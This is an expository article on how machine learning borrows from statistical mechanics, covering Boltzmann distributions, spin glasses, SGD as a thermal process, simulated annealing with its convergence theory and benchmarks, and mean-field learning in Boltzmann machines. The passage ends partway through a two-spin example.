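# Statistical mechanics and machine-learning theory: mean-field methods, simulated annealing and gradient descent

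## Which ideas of statistical mechanics does machine learning borrow?

Statistical mechanics is the branch of physics that derives the bulk behaviour of matter, such as its pressure, magnetisation or freezing point, from the probabilities of the arrangements its particles can take. Nobody can follow 10^25 water molecules one at a time, so the theory works with averages. Machine learning has a similar problem, because a neural network is a function with up to billions of adjustable parameters, called weights, and training changes all of them together. Since the 1980s, researchers have applied ideas from statistical mechanics to neural networks and adopted much of its vocabulary. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for early work of this kind.

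### States, energy and the Boltzmann distribution

A state is a complete microscopic description of a system, such as the position of every particle or the direction of every atomic magnet. The energy E assigns a number to each state, and a physical system tends to lower it. Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, treats statistical mechanics as a branch of probability theory in which any real-valued function of the state can serve as the energy, whatever its physical meaning.

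A system in contact with surroundings at temperature T keeps moving between states. In equilibrium it occupies state x with probability

p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−E(x)/T), summed over all states.

This is the Boltzmann distribution, or Gibbs distribution. The sum Z, which makes the probabilities add up to one, is the partition function. Temperature here is in units that make Boltzmann's constant equal to 1, and many papers write β for 1/T. A statistical ensemble is a probability distribution over all the states a system might be in.

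In a system with three states of energies 0, 1 and 2, the weights exp(−E/T) at T = 1 are 1, 0.37 and 0.14, so their sum Z is about 1.50 and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.2 the lowest state has a probability above 0.99. As T increases without limit, all three probabilities approach one third. As T approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the state of minimum energy, or is shared equally among such states if a system has several.

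So temperature sets a trade between low energy and spread, and the free energy puts this trade into one number. For any distribution q over the states, let U be the average energy and let S = −Σ q(x) ln q(x) be the entropy, which is zero when q sits on a single state and largest when q is uniform. The free energy is F = U − TS. To find the q that minimises it, take the logarithm of the Boltzmann formula, which gives E(x) = −T ln p(x) − T ln Z, and substitute this into U. The result is

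F(q) = −T ln Z + T Σ q(x) ln[q(x)/p(x)].

The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and p. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The Boltzmann distribution therefore minimises F, and the minimum is −T ln Z. *Inference and statistical physics* (2021) calls this result the variational principle. In the three-state system at T = 1, the Boltzmann distribution has U ≈ 0.42 and S ≈ 0.83, so F ≈ −0.41. F is higher when all the probability is on the lowest state (F = 0) or spread evenly over the three states (F ≈ −0.10).

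Since F = −T ln Z at equilibrium, anyone who knows Z as a function of temperature can obtain the average energy and the entropy by differentiating, but Z is hard to compute.

### Magnets and spin glasses

The standard example is the Ising model of a magnet. It has N spins, each equal to +1 or −1, on the points of a lattice, with energy

E = −J Σ σᵢσⱼ − B Σ σᵢ,

where the first sum runs over neighbouring pairs, J is the strength of the coupling and B is an external magnetic field. With J positive, two neighbours that agree have a lower energy than two that disagree. There are 2^N states, and for 300 spins that is already more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Direct summation is hopeless, and clever summation has limits as well. *The Mean-Field Approximation* (2018) notes that computing Z exactly is NP-hard once the couplings form a network that cannot lie flat without crossings.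 In practice this means that no known algorithm handles every such case in a reasonable time, which is why so much of the subject consists of approximations.

Large systems can have sharp collective behaviour. In the Curie–Weiss model, every spin couples equally to every other. In Hohm's version with no field, the average spin is zero above T = 1 and takes one of two non-zero values below it. The average spin is an order parameter, a single quantity that summarises the state of the whole system, and the change at T = 1 is a phase transition. Strictly, phase transitions exist only in the thermodynamic limit, as N goes to infinity. But the properties of a bucket of water, which has finitely many molecules, change so steeply near 0 °C that the difference doesn't matter in practice.

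A spin glass has the same kind of spins but replaces the single J with a separate random coupling Jᵢⱼ for each pair, some positive and some negative. The couplings stay fixed while the spins change, and physicists call this fixed randomness quenched disorder. Its main consequence is frustration, which means that no arrangement of the spins satisfies every coupling. For example, four spins on the corners of a square can have couplings of +1 or −1 along the sides. If the product of the four couplings is +1, some arrangement satisfies all of them and the lowest energy is −4. If the product is −1, every arrangement violates at least one coupling, the lowest energy is −2, and several arrangements share it. In a large system, such conflicts create very many local minima of the energy, where the system can stay trapped for a long time.

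In the fully connected Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, the free energy per spin approaches the same value for almost every draw of the random couplings as the number of spins N grows. Gabrié (2019), in *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks*, describes this property, known as self-averaging, as one of the starting points for calculation, since the average over the disorder in the limit of large N describes a typical sample. Some quantities, such as the correlation between two particular spins, still vary from sample to sample.

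Neural network research borrowed directly from the study of spin glasses. In a Hopfield network, each unit is +1 or −1, and a unit switches to +1 when the weighted input from the others is positive and to −1 otherwise. Hohm shows that, with symmetric weights, these updates lower an energy identical to that of a spin glass until it reaches a local minimum. The units correspond to the spins and the weights to the couplings. In the analogy with training, the weights are instead the state, because training changes them, and the training data supply the quenched disorder.

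### Detailed balance and Langevin dynamics

The Boltzmann distribution gives the probability of each state of a system but doesn't specify how the system moves between states. Many kinds of motion lead to the same distribution. A convenient way to guarantee the right one is detailed balance, which requires every transition to be as frequent as its reverse in equilibrium. In the three-state system at T = 1, the state of energy 0 is e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as the state of energy 1, so the upward jump must have 1/e ≈ 0.37 times the probability of the downward jump. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992) use this condition in *Simulated Annealing* to show that the Metropolis rule, which accepts some uphill moves, has the Boltzmann distribution as its equilibrium distribution.

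Detailed balance is sufficient for a steady distribution but not necessary. For example, a system that only steps clockwise around a ring of three states visits all three equally often over time, so its distribution is steady, yet no transition occurs in reverse. Physicists do not call a steady state with a circulating current an equilibrium, and the Boltzmann formula need not apply to it.

For states that vary continuously, the standard motion is overdamped Langevin dynamics. A particle slides down the energy gradient while random kicks disturb it, and friction is so strong that it has no momentum:

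dw = −∇E(w) dt + √(2T) dB,

where w is the position and B is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. The stationary distribution is proportional to exp(−E(w)/T), and the motion satisfies detailed balance, as *A sharp uniform-in-time error estimate for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2022) sets out. The kicks in this equation have the same strength in every direction and at every position. The particle does not simply seek low energy, either: *The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching* (2026) describes the same process as a descent on the free energy, carried out in the space of probability distributions.

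At T = 0 the kicks in this equation vanish and only descent remains. *Introduction to the dynamics of disordered systems* (Folena, Manacorda and Zamponi, 2022) treats gradient descent as this zero-temperature case. The stationary law holds only after enough time has passed, which can be very long. In the paper's spin-glass models, below a certain temperature, the time needed to reach equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of spins.

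### Loss, gradient descent and SGD

Suppose the task is to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. The training set is a collection of P labelled pictures. For each picture a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, and the average over the set,

L(w) = (1/P) Σ ℓₖ(w),

is the training loss, a function of the weights w. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeats the step w ← w − η∇L(w). The learning rate η sets the size of the step. A low training loss is only a means to an end, since what the user wants is generalisation, meaning accuracy on pictures that were not in the training set.

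Calculating the gradient over all P examples at every step takes a lot of computation. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses a small random subset called a mini-batch. The mini-batch gradient equals the full gradient on average, and the difference between the two is called mini-batch noise.

An example with one weight and two training examples shows how this noise behaves. Suppose the two losses are (w − 1)²/2 and (w + 1)²/2. Their average is lowest at w = 0, where the full gradient is zero. But a mini-batch of one example gives a gradient of −1 or +1 there, so SGD with a fixed learning rate keeps moving. If the losses are instead w²/2 and w², both gradients are zero at the shared minimum, w = 0, and the noise shrinks to zero as the weight approaches it. An overparameterised network, which has enough weights to fit every training example exactly, resembles the second case. Langevin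 noise at a fixed positive temperature does not shrink near a minimum.

### The dictionary

*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) has a table that matches the loss with energy, SGD noise with an effective temperature, and flat minima with regions of high entropy. Calling the loss an energy is a choice of words, but calling SGD noise a temperature makes a falsifiable prediction about where the weights will end up.

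| Statistical mechanics | Machine learning | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| State | Weights of the network | Definition |
| Energy | Training loss | Definition, up to a choice of scale |
| Quenched disorder | Training set, fixed during training | Definition |
| Motion at zero temperature | Gradient descent on all the data, with very small steps | Exact in the limit of small steps |
| Thermodynamic limit | Networks of infinite width | Mathematical limit; its accuracy for real networks needs testing |
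| Temperature | Strength of mini-batch noise, often taken as proportional to learning rate over batch size | Hypothesis |
| Boltzmann distribution | Stationary distribution of SGD | Hypothesis |
| Cooling | Lowering the learning rate | Hypothesis |
| Spin-glass energy surface | Loss surface of a neural network | Hypothesis |
| Region of high entropy | Flat minimum, around which the loss rises slowly | Hypothesis, as an account of which minima SGD finds |

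Even the second row needs some care. The energy of a physical system grows with its size, but the training loss is an average and does not grow with the number of training examples, P. *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks* (2024) therefore defines the energy as P times the loss. Using the loss itself also works, but the temperature scale is then different. With 50,000 training examples, a temperature of 1 when the energy is the loss is equivalent to a temperature of 50,000 when the energy is P times the loss.

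### Algorithms, calculations and pictures

Machine learning has taken three different things from statistical mechanics. The most straightforward is an algorithm, simulated annealing, which searches for a minimum through random moves at a falling temperature. Krzakala and Zdeborová cite it as an early product of the connection between statistical physics and computer science. A salesman's route through forty cities has no physical temperature, but this doesn't matter because the user can judge the method by the length of the routes it finds.

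Any distribution with positive probabilities is a Boltzmann distribution if T = 1 and E = −ln p, so the methods physicists built for approximating Z and averaging over disorder apply to inference problems without any claim that the system is physical. However, the solvable model may not match the real network. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, credit the statistical mechanics tradition with satisfying theories of how simple models behave on average. Gabrié points out that the historical analyses cover only simple architectures and synthetic data.

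Machine learning also borrows the picture of training as a physical process, in which the weights fluctuate on the loss surface and settle as the noise subsides. This is an empirical claim, and it can fail. Huang and Deng note that SGD would settle into a Boltzmann distribution if its noise were equally strong in all directions and at all weights, but that real mini-batch noise varies with both. A weaker claim may still hold. In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that SGD at a fixed learning rate minimises the free energy U − TS, with a temperature that rises with the learning rate. They tested this on image classifiers of two sizes. The smaller network, which could not fit all its training data, behaved as predicted. In the larger one, which could, the measured temperature decayed towards zero at low learning rates, much as the example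 with two losses and a shared minimum would suggest.

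## How does simulated annealing work, and what is guaranteed?

Simulated annealing grew out of a method for computing averages. In the early 1950s, a group at Los Alamos wanted to calculate the pressure of a fluid of hard discs, which depends on an average over the Boltzmann distribution of 224 particles. In *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines*, Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues (1953) generated arrangements of the particles with probability proportional to exp(−E/T) and weighted them equally. The alternative was to place the particles at random many times and weight each arrangement by exp(−E/T), but in a dense fluid almost every random arrangement has a weight close to zero, so nearly all the computing would be wasted.

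Their algorithm moves one particle a small random distance and computes the change in energy, ΔE. If the energy falls or stays the same, the move stands. If it rises, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the move only if the number is below exp(−ΔE/T). The probability of accepting a move is therefore

min(1, exp(−ΔE/T)).

At T = 1 the algorithm accepts 37% of the moves that raise the energy by 1, and at T = 0.2 it accepts about 0.7%. When the algorithm rejects a move, it counts the old arrangement again in the average. The rule uses only the ratio of two probabilities, so the partition function Z, which nobody can compute for such a system, cancels out.

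The rule satisfies detailed balance because it accepts every attempted move down in energy but only a fraction exp(−ΔE/T) of attempts at the reverse move. The Boltzmann distribution is therefore its equilibrium, but Metropolis and colleagues noted that their proof does not show how quickly the algorithm reaches it. The speed depends partly on the size of the trial moves, because the algorithm rejects most large moves and tiny ones hardly change the arrangement. On the MANIAC computer, each point on their pressure curve took four to five hours.

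### From sampling to optimisation

At low temperature the Boltzmann distribution concentrates on the states of lowest energy, so an algorithm that samples from it can also search for a minimum. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, applied this at IBM, where engineers had to lay out computers with thousands of components. They replaced the energy with a cost function for the design. The usual method at the time, iterative improvement, made small changes and kept only those that lowered the cost function, until no further change helped. This resembles quenching, in which a hot liquid cools so quickly that it sets as a glass full of defects. Growing a good crystal requires annealing, which means melting the material and then cooling it slowly, especially near the freezing point.

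In Bratislava, Černý (1985), in *Thermodynamical Approach to the Traveling Salesman Problem*, arrived at the same method independently. It runs as follows.

1. Choose a starting solution and a temperature so high that the algorithm accepts most moves.
2. Pick a random neighbour of the current solution, meaning one that differs from it by a small change, and compute the difference in cost, ΔE.
3. Move to the neighbour with probability min(1, exp(−ΔE/T)). Otherwise stay.
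4. After a set number of trials, multiply T by a constant slightly below 1. This is geometric cooling.
5. Stop when several temperatures in a row have brought hardly any accepted moves, and return the best solution found so far.

The 1983 experiment on dividing up a chip started at T = 10 and multiplied the temperature by 0.9 at each step, reaching about 0.1 after 44 steps. A cooling schedule lists the temperatures and the time to spend at each. Kirkpatrick (1984), a follow-up also called *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, described how a program can set its own schedule. The program doubles the temperature until it accepts 80% of moves, then starts cooling. It cools more slowly where the average cost is falling fast, a sign of freezing.

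The choice of neighbours matters at least as much. Černý placed 100 cities evenly around a circle of radius 1, where the shortest round trip follows the circle and has length 6.28. Starting from a random tour of length 150.9, his program found the optimum after 25,000 trials. Its basic move reversed the order of a stretch of the route. With a move that only swapped two cities, the program got stuck in much longer tours, because removing a loop from the route then required passing through many worse tours. Černý remarked that his discussion contained "perhaps more poetry than mathematics", and he offered no proof of convergence.

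### Chips and tours

The first problem in the 1983 paper was to divide the circuits of a microprocessor between two chips. A signal that crosses from one chip to the other is slow and needs a pin on each, so there should be few crossings, but the chips should also carry about the same number of circuits. Give circuit i the value sᵢ = +1 or −1 according to its chip, and let aᵢⱼ be the number of signals between circuits i and j. The number of crossings is then the sum of aᵢⱼ(1 − sᵢsⱼ)/2 over all pairs, and a penalty for imbalance is λ(Σsᵢ)². Adding the two and dropping constants gives

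E = Σ (2λ − aᵢⱼ/2) sᵢsⱼ,

which has the form of a spin-glass energy. Connected circuits favour the same chip, while the penalty favours different chips for every pair, so there is frustration. Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew a practical lesson from the physics: spin glasses have many states of nearly the lowest energy, so there should be many nearly optimal designs, and hunting for the very best one is hardly worth the trouble.

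The design had about 5,000 logic gates. Random assignment required about 3,000 pins on each chip. Several runs that accepted only improvements ended at around 700 pins per chip, while annealing reached 353 and 321 pins on the two chips. When the penalty ignored small imbalances, the counts fell to 271 and 183.

The next problem was placing 98 chips on a 10-by-10 grid in the IBM 3081 computer. In 12 minutes of computing, annealing found a layout with about 10% less estimated wire length and about 30% lower congestion peaks than the engineers' own. Its advantage was smaller in routing the wires. Annealing lowered the peak wire density by 57% relative to random routes, but every other method tested lowered it by more than 45%.

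They also tested tours of up to 6,000 randomly placed cities, when the largest published exact solution for cities in a plane had 318. They divided each tour's length by √(NA), where N is the number of cities and A the area, to make problems of different sizes comparable. Always going to the nearest unvisited city gave about 1.12, and annealing gave 0.95 or less. In Kirkpatrick's follow-up, on eight problems with 400 cities, annealing averaged 0.944. An exhaustive local search that replaced up to three links of the route at a time averaged 0.966 and took 544 seconds, compared with 420 for annealing.

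Kirkpatrick and colleagues attributed these results partly to the escape from local minima, but they thought it more important that the algorithm used what they called an adaptive form of divide and conquer. With 400 cities clustered in nine separate regions, it settled the long journeys between regions at higher temperatures and the details within each region at lower ones. The process was adaptive because nobody had programmed the regions into the algorithm.

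### Hajek's theorem

How slowly must the temperature fall for the method to be certain of success in the long run? Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, gave an exact answer for problems with finitely many states. Define the depth of a local minimum as the smallest climb in energy that leads out of it to a state of lower energy. Suppose the temperature at step t is

T(t) = c / ln(1 + t).

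Then the probability that the current state is a global minimum tends to 1 if and only if c is at least the depth of the deepest local minimum that is not global.

A row of three states with energies 1, 3 and 0 shows where the condition comes from. The left state is a local minimum of depth 2, because the only way out is through the state of energy 3. At step t, a climb of 2 succeeds with probability exp(−2/T), which under this schedule equals (1 + t)^(−2/c). If c = 2, this is 1/(1 + t). Multiplying the probabilities of failure shows that the probability of not having left after t attempts is 1/(t + 1), which goes to zero. If c = 1, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/(1 + t)², and the probability of never leaving is exactly one half, because the temperature falls too fast.

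Cooling safely takes many steps, even for three states that anyone could check by hand. With c = 2, the temperature reaches 0.25 after about 3,000 steps, and at that temperature the Boltzmann distribution still gives the wrong minimum a probability of nearly 2%. Reaching T = 0.1 takes about 485 million steps, and reaching T = 0.05 takes about 2 × 10^17, because halving the temperature squares the number of steps.

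Geometric cooling violates Hajek's condition. The probability of climbing out of a minimum falls so quickly that its sum over all steps is finite, so a run can stay in a poor minimum forever. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the geometric cooling people use, and the schedule it does cover is too slow for most practical problems.

### Why the guarantee is weak

Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis asked what the logarithmic schedule guarantees within a limited time. If c exceeds the critical depth, the probability that a run of t steps never visits a global minimum is at most A/t^a, where A and a are positive constants that depend on the problem. For a random walk that ignores the cost function, the corresponding bound is B·exp(−bt), with B and b also positive constants, and this bound is smaller for very large t.

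These bounds do not show that wandering at random is the better algorithm, because their constants are often much larger than the number of states. A bound of A/t^a on a probability is uninformative until t exceeds A^(1/a), since before then the bound is greater than 1. By that time, an exhaustive search, which looks at every state once, would often have finished with certainty. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis therefore concluded that the analysis "cannot even establish that simulated annealing is preferable to exhaustive search".

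A more useful theory would bound the running time in terms of problem size, but little such theory existed in 1992. Sasaki and Hajek had studied maximum matching, which means pairing up as many connected points of a network as possible. If each point has a limited number of connections, annealing at a fixed temperature finds an optimum in an expected time of order n⁵ for n points, which is slower than other algorithms. Without that limit, no annealing-type algorithm finishes in polynomial expected time, whatever its temperature schedule. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis also found no convincing theoretical argument for lowering the temperature rather than holding it at one well-chosen value.

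Part of this gap has since closed. *Theoretically Grounded Acceleration Techniques for Simulated Annealing* (Robini, 2012) reviews Olivier Catoni's results for runs whose length N the user fixes in advance. The probability of ending outside the global minima can fall no faster than roughly N^(−1/D), where D measures the difficulty of the energy surface, and geometric schedules adjusted to N achieve this rate. With D = 2, halving the risk of failure takes about four times as many steps. This is the best justification for geometric cooling, though it applies to large N and depends on D, which the user seldom knows. Robini also cites experiments in which a correctly chosen constant temperature performed about as well as cooling. There is no general way to choose that temperature, and a cooling schedule avoids the problem by passing through a range of temperatures.

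### Tests against rival algorithms

The case for annealing therefore rests on experiments, and the early ones compared it with weak methods. Johnson, Aragon and colleagues (1989), in the first part of a study also called *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, pointed out that the 1983 paper had ignored the Kernighan–Lin algorithm, for many years the standard method for dividing a graph. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with links between some pairs. The task is to split the vertices into two halves with as few links as possible between the halves. Kernighan–Lin is a fast local search with an elaborate form of backtracking.

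On a random graph with 500 vertices, one annealing run took about six minutes and one run of simple local search took one second, so a fair test must allow local search many runs. Johnson and colleagues ran it 3.6 million times, which at these speeds took more computing time than 1,000 annealing runs. Its best result cut 232 links, still worse than the 225 cut by the worst of the 1,000 annealing runs. Annealing's advantage over local search therefore doesn't come only from its longer running time. Its margin over Kernighan–Lin was far narrower. A single annealing run averaged 213.3 links, and the best of 100 Kernighan–Lin runs, which together took about as long, averaged 214.3.

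They then compared the best of five annealing runs with what the other two methods found in the same time. The table gives their results for graphs with 1,000 vertices, as percentages above the best cut found in the study. In the geometric graphs, the vertices are random points in a square, and links join points that are close together.

| Type of graph | Average links per vertex (approx.) | Local search | Kernighan–Lin | Annealing |
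|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.5 | 72.4 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Random | 5 | 19.9 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Random | 10 | 7.6 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Random | 20 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Geometric | 5 | 3,217 | 909 | 1,095 |
| Geometric | 10 | 443 | 44.4 | 137 |
| Geometric | 20 | 82.5 | 1.3 | 15.7 |
| Geometric | 40 | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The percentages for the sparsest geometric graph look so large because the best cut had only three links, while Kernighan–Lin found cuts of about 30 and annealing about 36. Still, annealing did worse on all four geometric graphs, which may be closer to real applications than purely random graphs are. Johnson and colleagues suspected that good solutions of a geometric graph lie far apart, separated by long chains of worse ones, so a run that settles near the wrong solution seldom escapes.

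Results on other problems were just as uneven. In the second part of the study, Johnson, Schevon and colleagues (1991) tested annealing on graph colouring, where linked vertices must have different colours and the aim is to use few. Given a great deal of computing time, annealing could beat the traditional methods on certain types of graph. They also tested it on number partitioning, which divides a list of numbers into two groups with sums as equal as possible. There it was not competitive with a specialised algorithm except on small problems, and with equal time it couldn't even beat repeated local search. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis report from the same series of experiments that, on the travelling-salesman problem, annealing consistently beat repeated local searches that exchange two or three links but lost consistently to the Lin–Kernighan algorithm, which decides at each step how many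 links to exchange.

Annealing seems strongest where no one has found a good specialised method, or where its steps take very little computation. Max-cut is the problem of splitting a graph into two groups of nodes so that the links between them have the greatest total weight, which is equivalent to finding the lowest energy of a spin glass. Myklebust (2015), in *Solving maximum cut problems by simulated annealing*, wrote a plain implementation that used no special property of the problem. Within a few minutes of computation, it improved on the best solutions then known for 40 of 89 standard test cases.

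Johnson and colleagues also doubted that the details of the analogy with physics had much to do with performance, and they tested ideas from physics as they would any others. In one of these experiments, they started at a temperature where the algorithm accepted 40% of moves instead of 90%. The cuts were as good and the runs took less than half the time, so the long stay in the "molten" state had not improved the cuts.

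### Threshold accepting

Annealing can work even without accepting uphill moves at random. In 1990 Moscato and Fontanari, and independently Dueck and Scheuer, proposed a deterministic rule that accepts every move unless it raises the cost by at least a threshold amount, which is lowered over time. The method is now known by Dueck and Scheuer's name for it, threshold accepting. Moscato and Fontanari concluded from their experiments that the randomness of the Metropolis rule plays no major role in finding near-optimal solutions. They thought annealing succeeds because a high temperature smooths out the cost surface and cooling gradually brings out its minima, which is close to the divide-and-conquer explanation of 1983.

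In 2001 Franz, Hoffmann and Salamon proved that the deterministic rule is optimal within a large class of algorithms that walk at random over an energy surface. A short calculation makes this plausible. The Metropolis rule accepts an uphill move if a uniform random number u is below exp(−ΔE/T), which is equivalent to ΔE < −T ln u. The Metropolis algorithm is therefore a form of threshold accepting that draws a new random threshold, with mean T, at every step. If the rules for all other steps are held fixed, the expected final cost is an average over the thresholds the algorithm might draw at this step, so at least one fixed threshold must do as well as the average. The same argument applies to each step in turn.

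In the row of three states with energies 1, 3 and 0, a fixed threshold of 2.5 always allows the climb of 2 out of the left state and never allows the climb of 3 out of the right state, so the walk soon reaches the global minimum and stays there. The Metropolis rule at T = 0.25 accepts the climb of 2 only once in about 3,000 attempts. But a threshold of 1.5 would trap the walk in the left state permanently, while the Metropolis rule at any positive temperature would eventually get out. The theorem establishes that good thresholds exist, but finding them requires knowing the barriers, which the user normally doesn't.

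Threshold accepting also cannot be used to compute averages over the Boltzmann distribution, which the Los Alamos group wanted, because it does not satisfy detailed balance. Robini cites a proof that the Metropolis formula is the only acceptance rule that takes every downhill move, depends only on the difference in energy, and satisfies detailed balance. A fixed threshold meets the first two conditions but not the third, because in the example the walk can enter the right state but cannot leave it. Threshold accepting can still be used to search for a short route in the travelling salesman problem.

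## How do mean-field approximations replace random sampling with equations?

Some learning algorithms need to compute averages over the Boltzmann distribution thousands of times. Threshold accepting cannot compute these averages, and random sampling is slow. A mean-field approximation replaces the fluctuating values of each unit's neighbours with their averages. This leaves one equation per unit, and a computer can solve the equations by repeated substitution without simulating random moves.

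### Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines

The approximation came into machine learning through networks with a spin-glass energy. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) used the local minima of such an energy as memories. A network that starts from a damaged copy of a stored pattern usually settles into the original. To store patterns, Hopfield set the weight between two units to the number of patterns in which they agree minus the number in which they disagree. When the network is in a stored pattern, each unit's input then pushes the unit toward its current value, but the other patterns add interference of random sign.

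In simulations with 30 units and five patterns, a network that started with up to five units wrong reached the nearest memory more than 90% of the time. With 100 units, five patterns were almost always stable, but when the network stored 15 patterns, about half of them drifted into quite different states. Hopfield estimated that a network could store at most about 0.15 patterns per unit.

Falling into the nearest minimum suits a memory, but not a network that has to find the best interpretation of a blurred picture. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, therefore made the units random. Write the energy as

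E = −Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ − Σ hᵢsᵢ,

where the first sum runs over pairs of units, Jᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, and hᵢ is a bias. Each sᵢ is +1 (on) or −1 (off). The 1985 paper used 1 and 0, which changes only constants. A unit with input xᵢ = Σ Jᵢⱼsⱼ + hᵢ switches on with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−2xᵢ/T)),

whatever its value was before. If the units keep updating in this way, the network eventually reaches the Boltzmann distribution. Ackley and colleagues named it the Boltzmann machine, and they used simulated annealing to bring it to equilibrium faster.

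Some of the units are visible, and the data specify their values. The others are hidden and let the machine represent regularities that pairwise weights between visible units alone cannot express, such as the rule that an even number of three visible units must be on.

### The learning rule

Training should make the machine, when it runs freely, produce visible patterns with the same frequencies as the data. Set T = 1. The probability of a visible pattern v is a sum over all states h of the hidden units, so

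ln P(v) = ln Σₕ exp(−E(v,h)) − ln Z.

Since −E contains the term Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, differentiating either logarithm with respect to Jᵢⱼ gives an average of sᵢsⱼ. The first logarithm gives the average with the visible units held at v, or "clamped". The second gives the average with all units free. Averaged over the data, the gradient of ln P(v) is therefore

⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩clamped − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩free.

Learning raises a weight if the two units it connects agree more often when the machine is given data than when it runs freely, and lowers the weight if they agree less often. The rule uses only the behaviour of those two units, although the best value of each weight depends on all the other weights.

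Ackley and colleagues tested the rule on "encoder" problems. In the smallest, two groups of four visible units communicate only through two hidden units. Exactly one unit is on in each group, and the two active units must correspond, so the machine has to learn a two-bit code for four messages. It succeeded in all 250 tests, after a median of 110 learning cycles. But each cycle involved 16 annealings, eight with clamped units and eight without, so a network of only ten units needed about 1,760 annealings. With eight messages and three hidden units, 16 of 20 runs found a complete code. The median was 1,570 cycles, or about 50,000 annealings.

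Annealing only brings the machine to equilibrium. The machine must then collect enough samples to estimate the difference between two averages, and that difference may be small even when both averages are large. If each average comes from n independent samples, the difference has a standard error of up to √(2/n), so reducing the error to 0.01 can take 20,000 samples in each phase.

The errors can also bias learning. *An Efficient Learning Procedure for Deep Boltzmann Machines* (Salakhutdinov and Hinton, 2012) describes how the errors drive the weights towards regions where each hidden unit is almost always on or almost always off. The estimates vary less there, so the weights move more slowly and tend to stay. Hidden units also create local minima in the learning problem, and Ackley and colleagues had suggested that noise might help the weights escape these by occasionally moving them in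 the wrong direction.

### Deriving the mean-field equations

The Boltzmann distribution minimises the free energy F = U − TS over all distributions. The mean-field approximation minimises F over only those distributions in which every unit is independent of the others. Such a distribution needs only one number per unit, the unit's average value mᵢ. Unit i is on with probability (1 + mᵢ)/2 and off with probability (1 − mᵢ)/2.

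For independent units the average of sᵢsⱼ is mᵢmⱼ, and the average energy is

U = −Σ Jᵢⱼmᵢmⱼ − Σ hᵢmᵢ.

The entropy is the sum of the entropies of the single units:

S = −Σ [ (1 + mᵢ)/2 · ln((1 + mᵢ)/2) + (1 − mᵢ)/2 · ln((1 − mᵢ)/2) ].

Its derivative with respect to mᵢ is −½ ln[(1 + mᵢ)/(1 − mᵢ)], which is minus the inverse hyperbolic tangent of mᵢ. Setting the derivative of U − TS to zero gives

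T artanh(mᵢ) = Σ Jᵢⱼmⱼ + hᵢ,

or, with β = 1/T,

**mᵢ = tanh(β(Σ Jᵢⱼmⱼ + hᵢ)).**

When the neighbours of unit i in the random network have fixed values sⱼ, the average value of unit i is exactly tanh(β(Σ Jᵢⱼsⱼ + hᵢ)). The mean-field approximation replaces the fluctuating values sⱼ with their averages mⱼ, which gives the equation mᵢ = tanh(β(Σ Jᵢⱼmⱼ + hᵢ)).

The mean-field equations replace the sum over 2^N states with a calculation on N averages. They can be solved by starting from small random values and updating one mᵢ at a time. With the other averages fixed, F has a single minimum in mᵢ, and the formula gives its position, so no update can raise F.

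*A Mean Field Theory Learning Algorithm for Neural Networks* (Peterson and Anderson, 1987) put these averages into the Boltzmann machine's learning rule, making the change in each weight proportional to mᵢmⱼ(clamped) − mᵢmⱼ(free). Peterson and Anderson tested the rule on exclusive-or (deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on), the encoder problem, and detecting line symmetry. Learning was 10 to 30 times faster than with sampling, and generally better. *Explorations of the mean field theory learning algorithm* (Peterson and Hartman, 1989) compared the mean-field algorithm with back-propagation, the standard way of computing gradients in layered networks. On two recognition problems, the methods generalised about equally well, and the mean-field algorithm usually needed substantially fewer passes through the data.

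At first only analogy and simulations supported the new rule, because putting approximate averages into a correct gradient formula doesn't guarantee that the result is the gradient of any function. Hinton (1989) showed in *Deterministic Boltzmann Learning Performs Steepest Descent in Weight-Space* that the rule follows the gradient of a difference between two mean-field free energies. Changing a weight affects the minimum free energy directly, through the term −Jᵢⱼmᵢmⱼ, and indirectly, by shifting the averages. But at a minimum, a small shift in the averages leaves F unchanged to first order, so the derivative of the minimum free energy is exactly −mᵢmⱼ. With a suitable definition of the probability that the network assigns to an output, the rule performs steepest descent in the same function as for the original machine, except at rare discontinuities where the network settles into a different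 minimum.

### An example with two spins

Hinton's result concerns the direction of learning for a given approximation, and the approximation itself can be poor. Take two spins with coupling J and no bias. The two states in which the spins agree have energy −J and the other two have energy +J, so the exact correlation is

⟨s₁s₂⟩ = tanh(βJ).

Each spin is up half the time, so both averages are exactly zero at every positive temperature.

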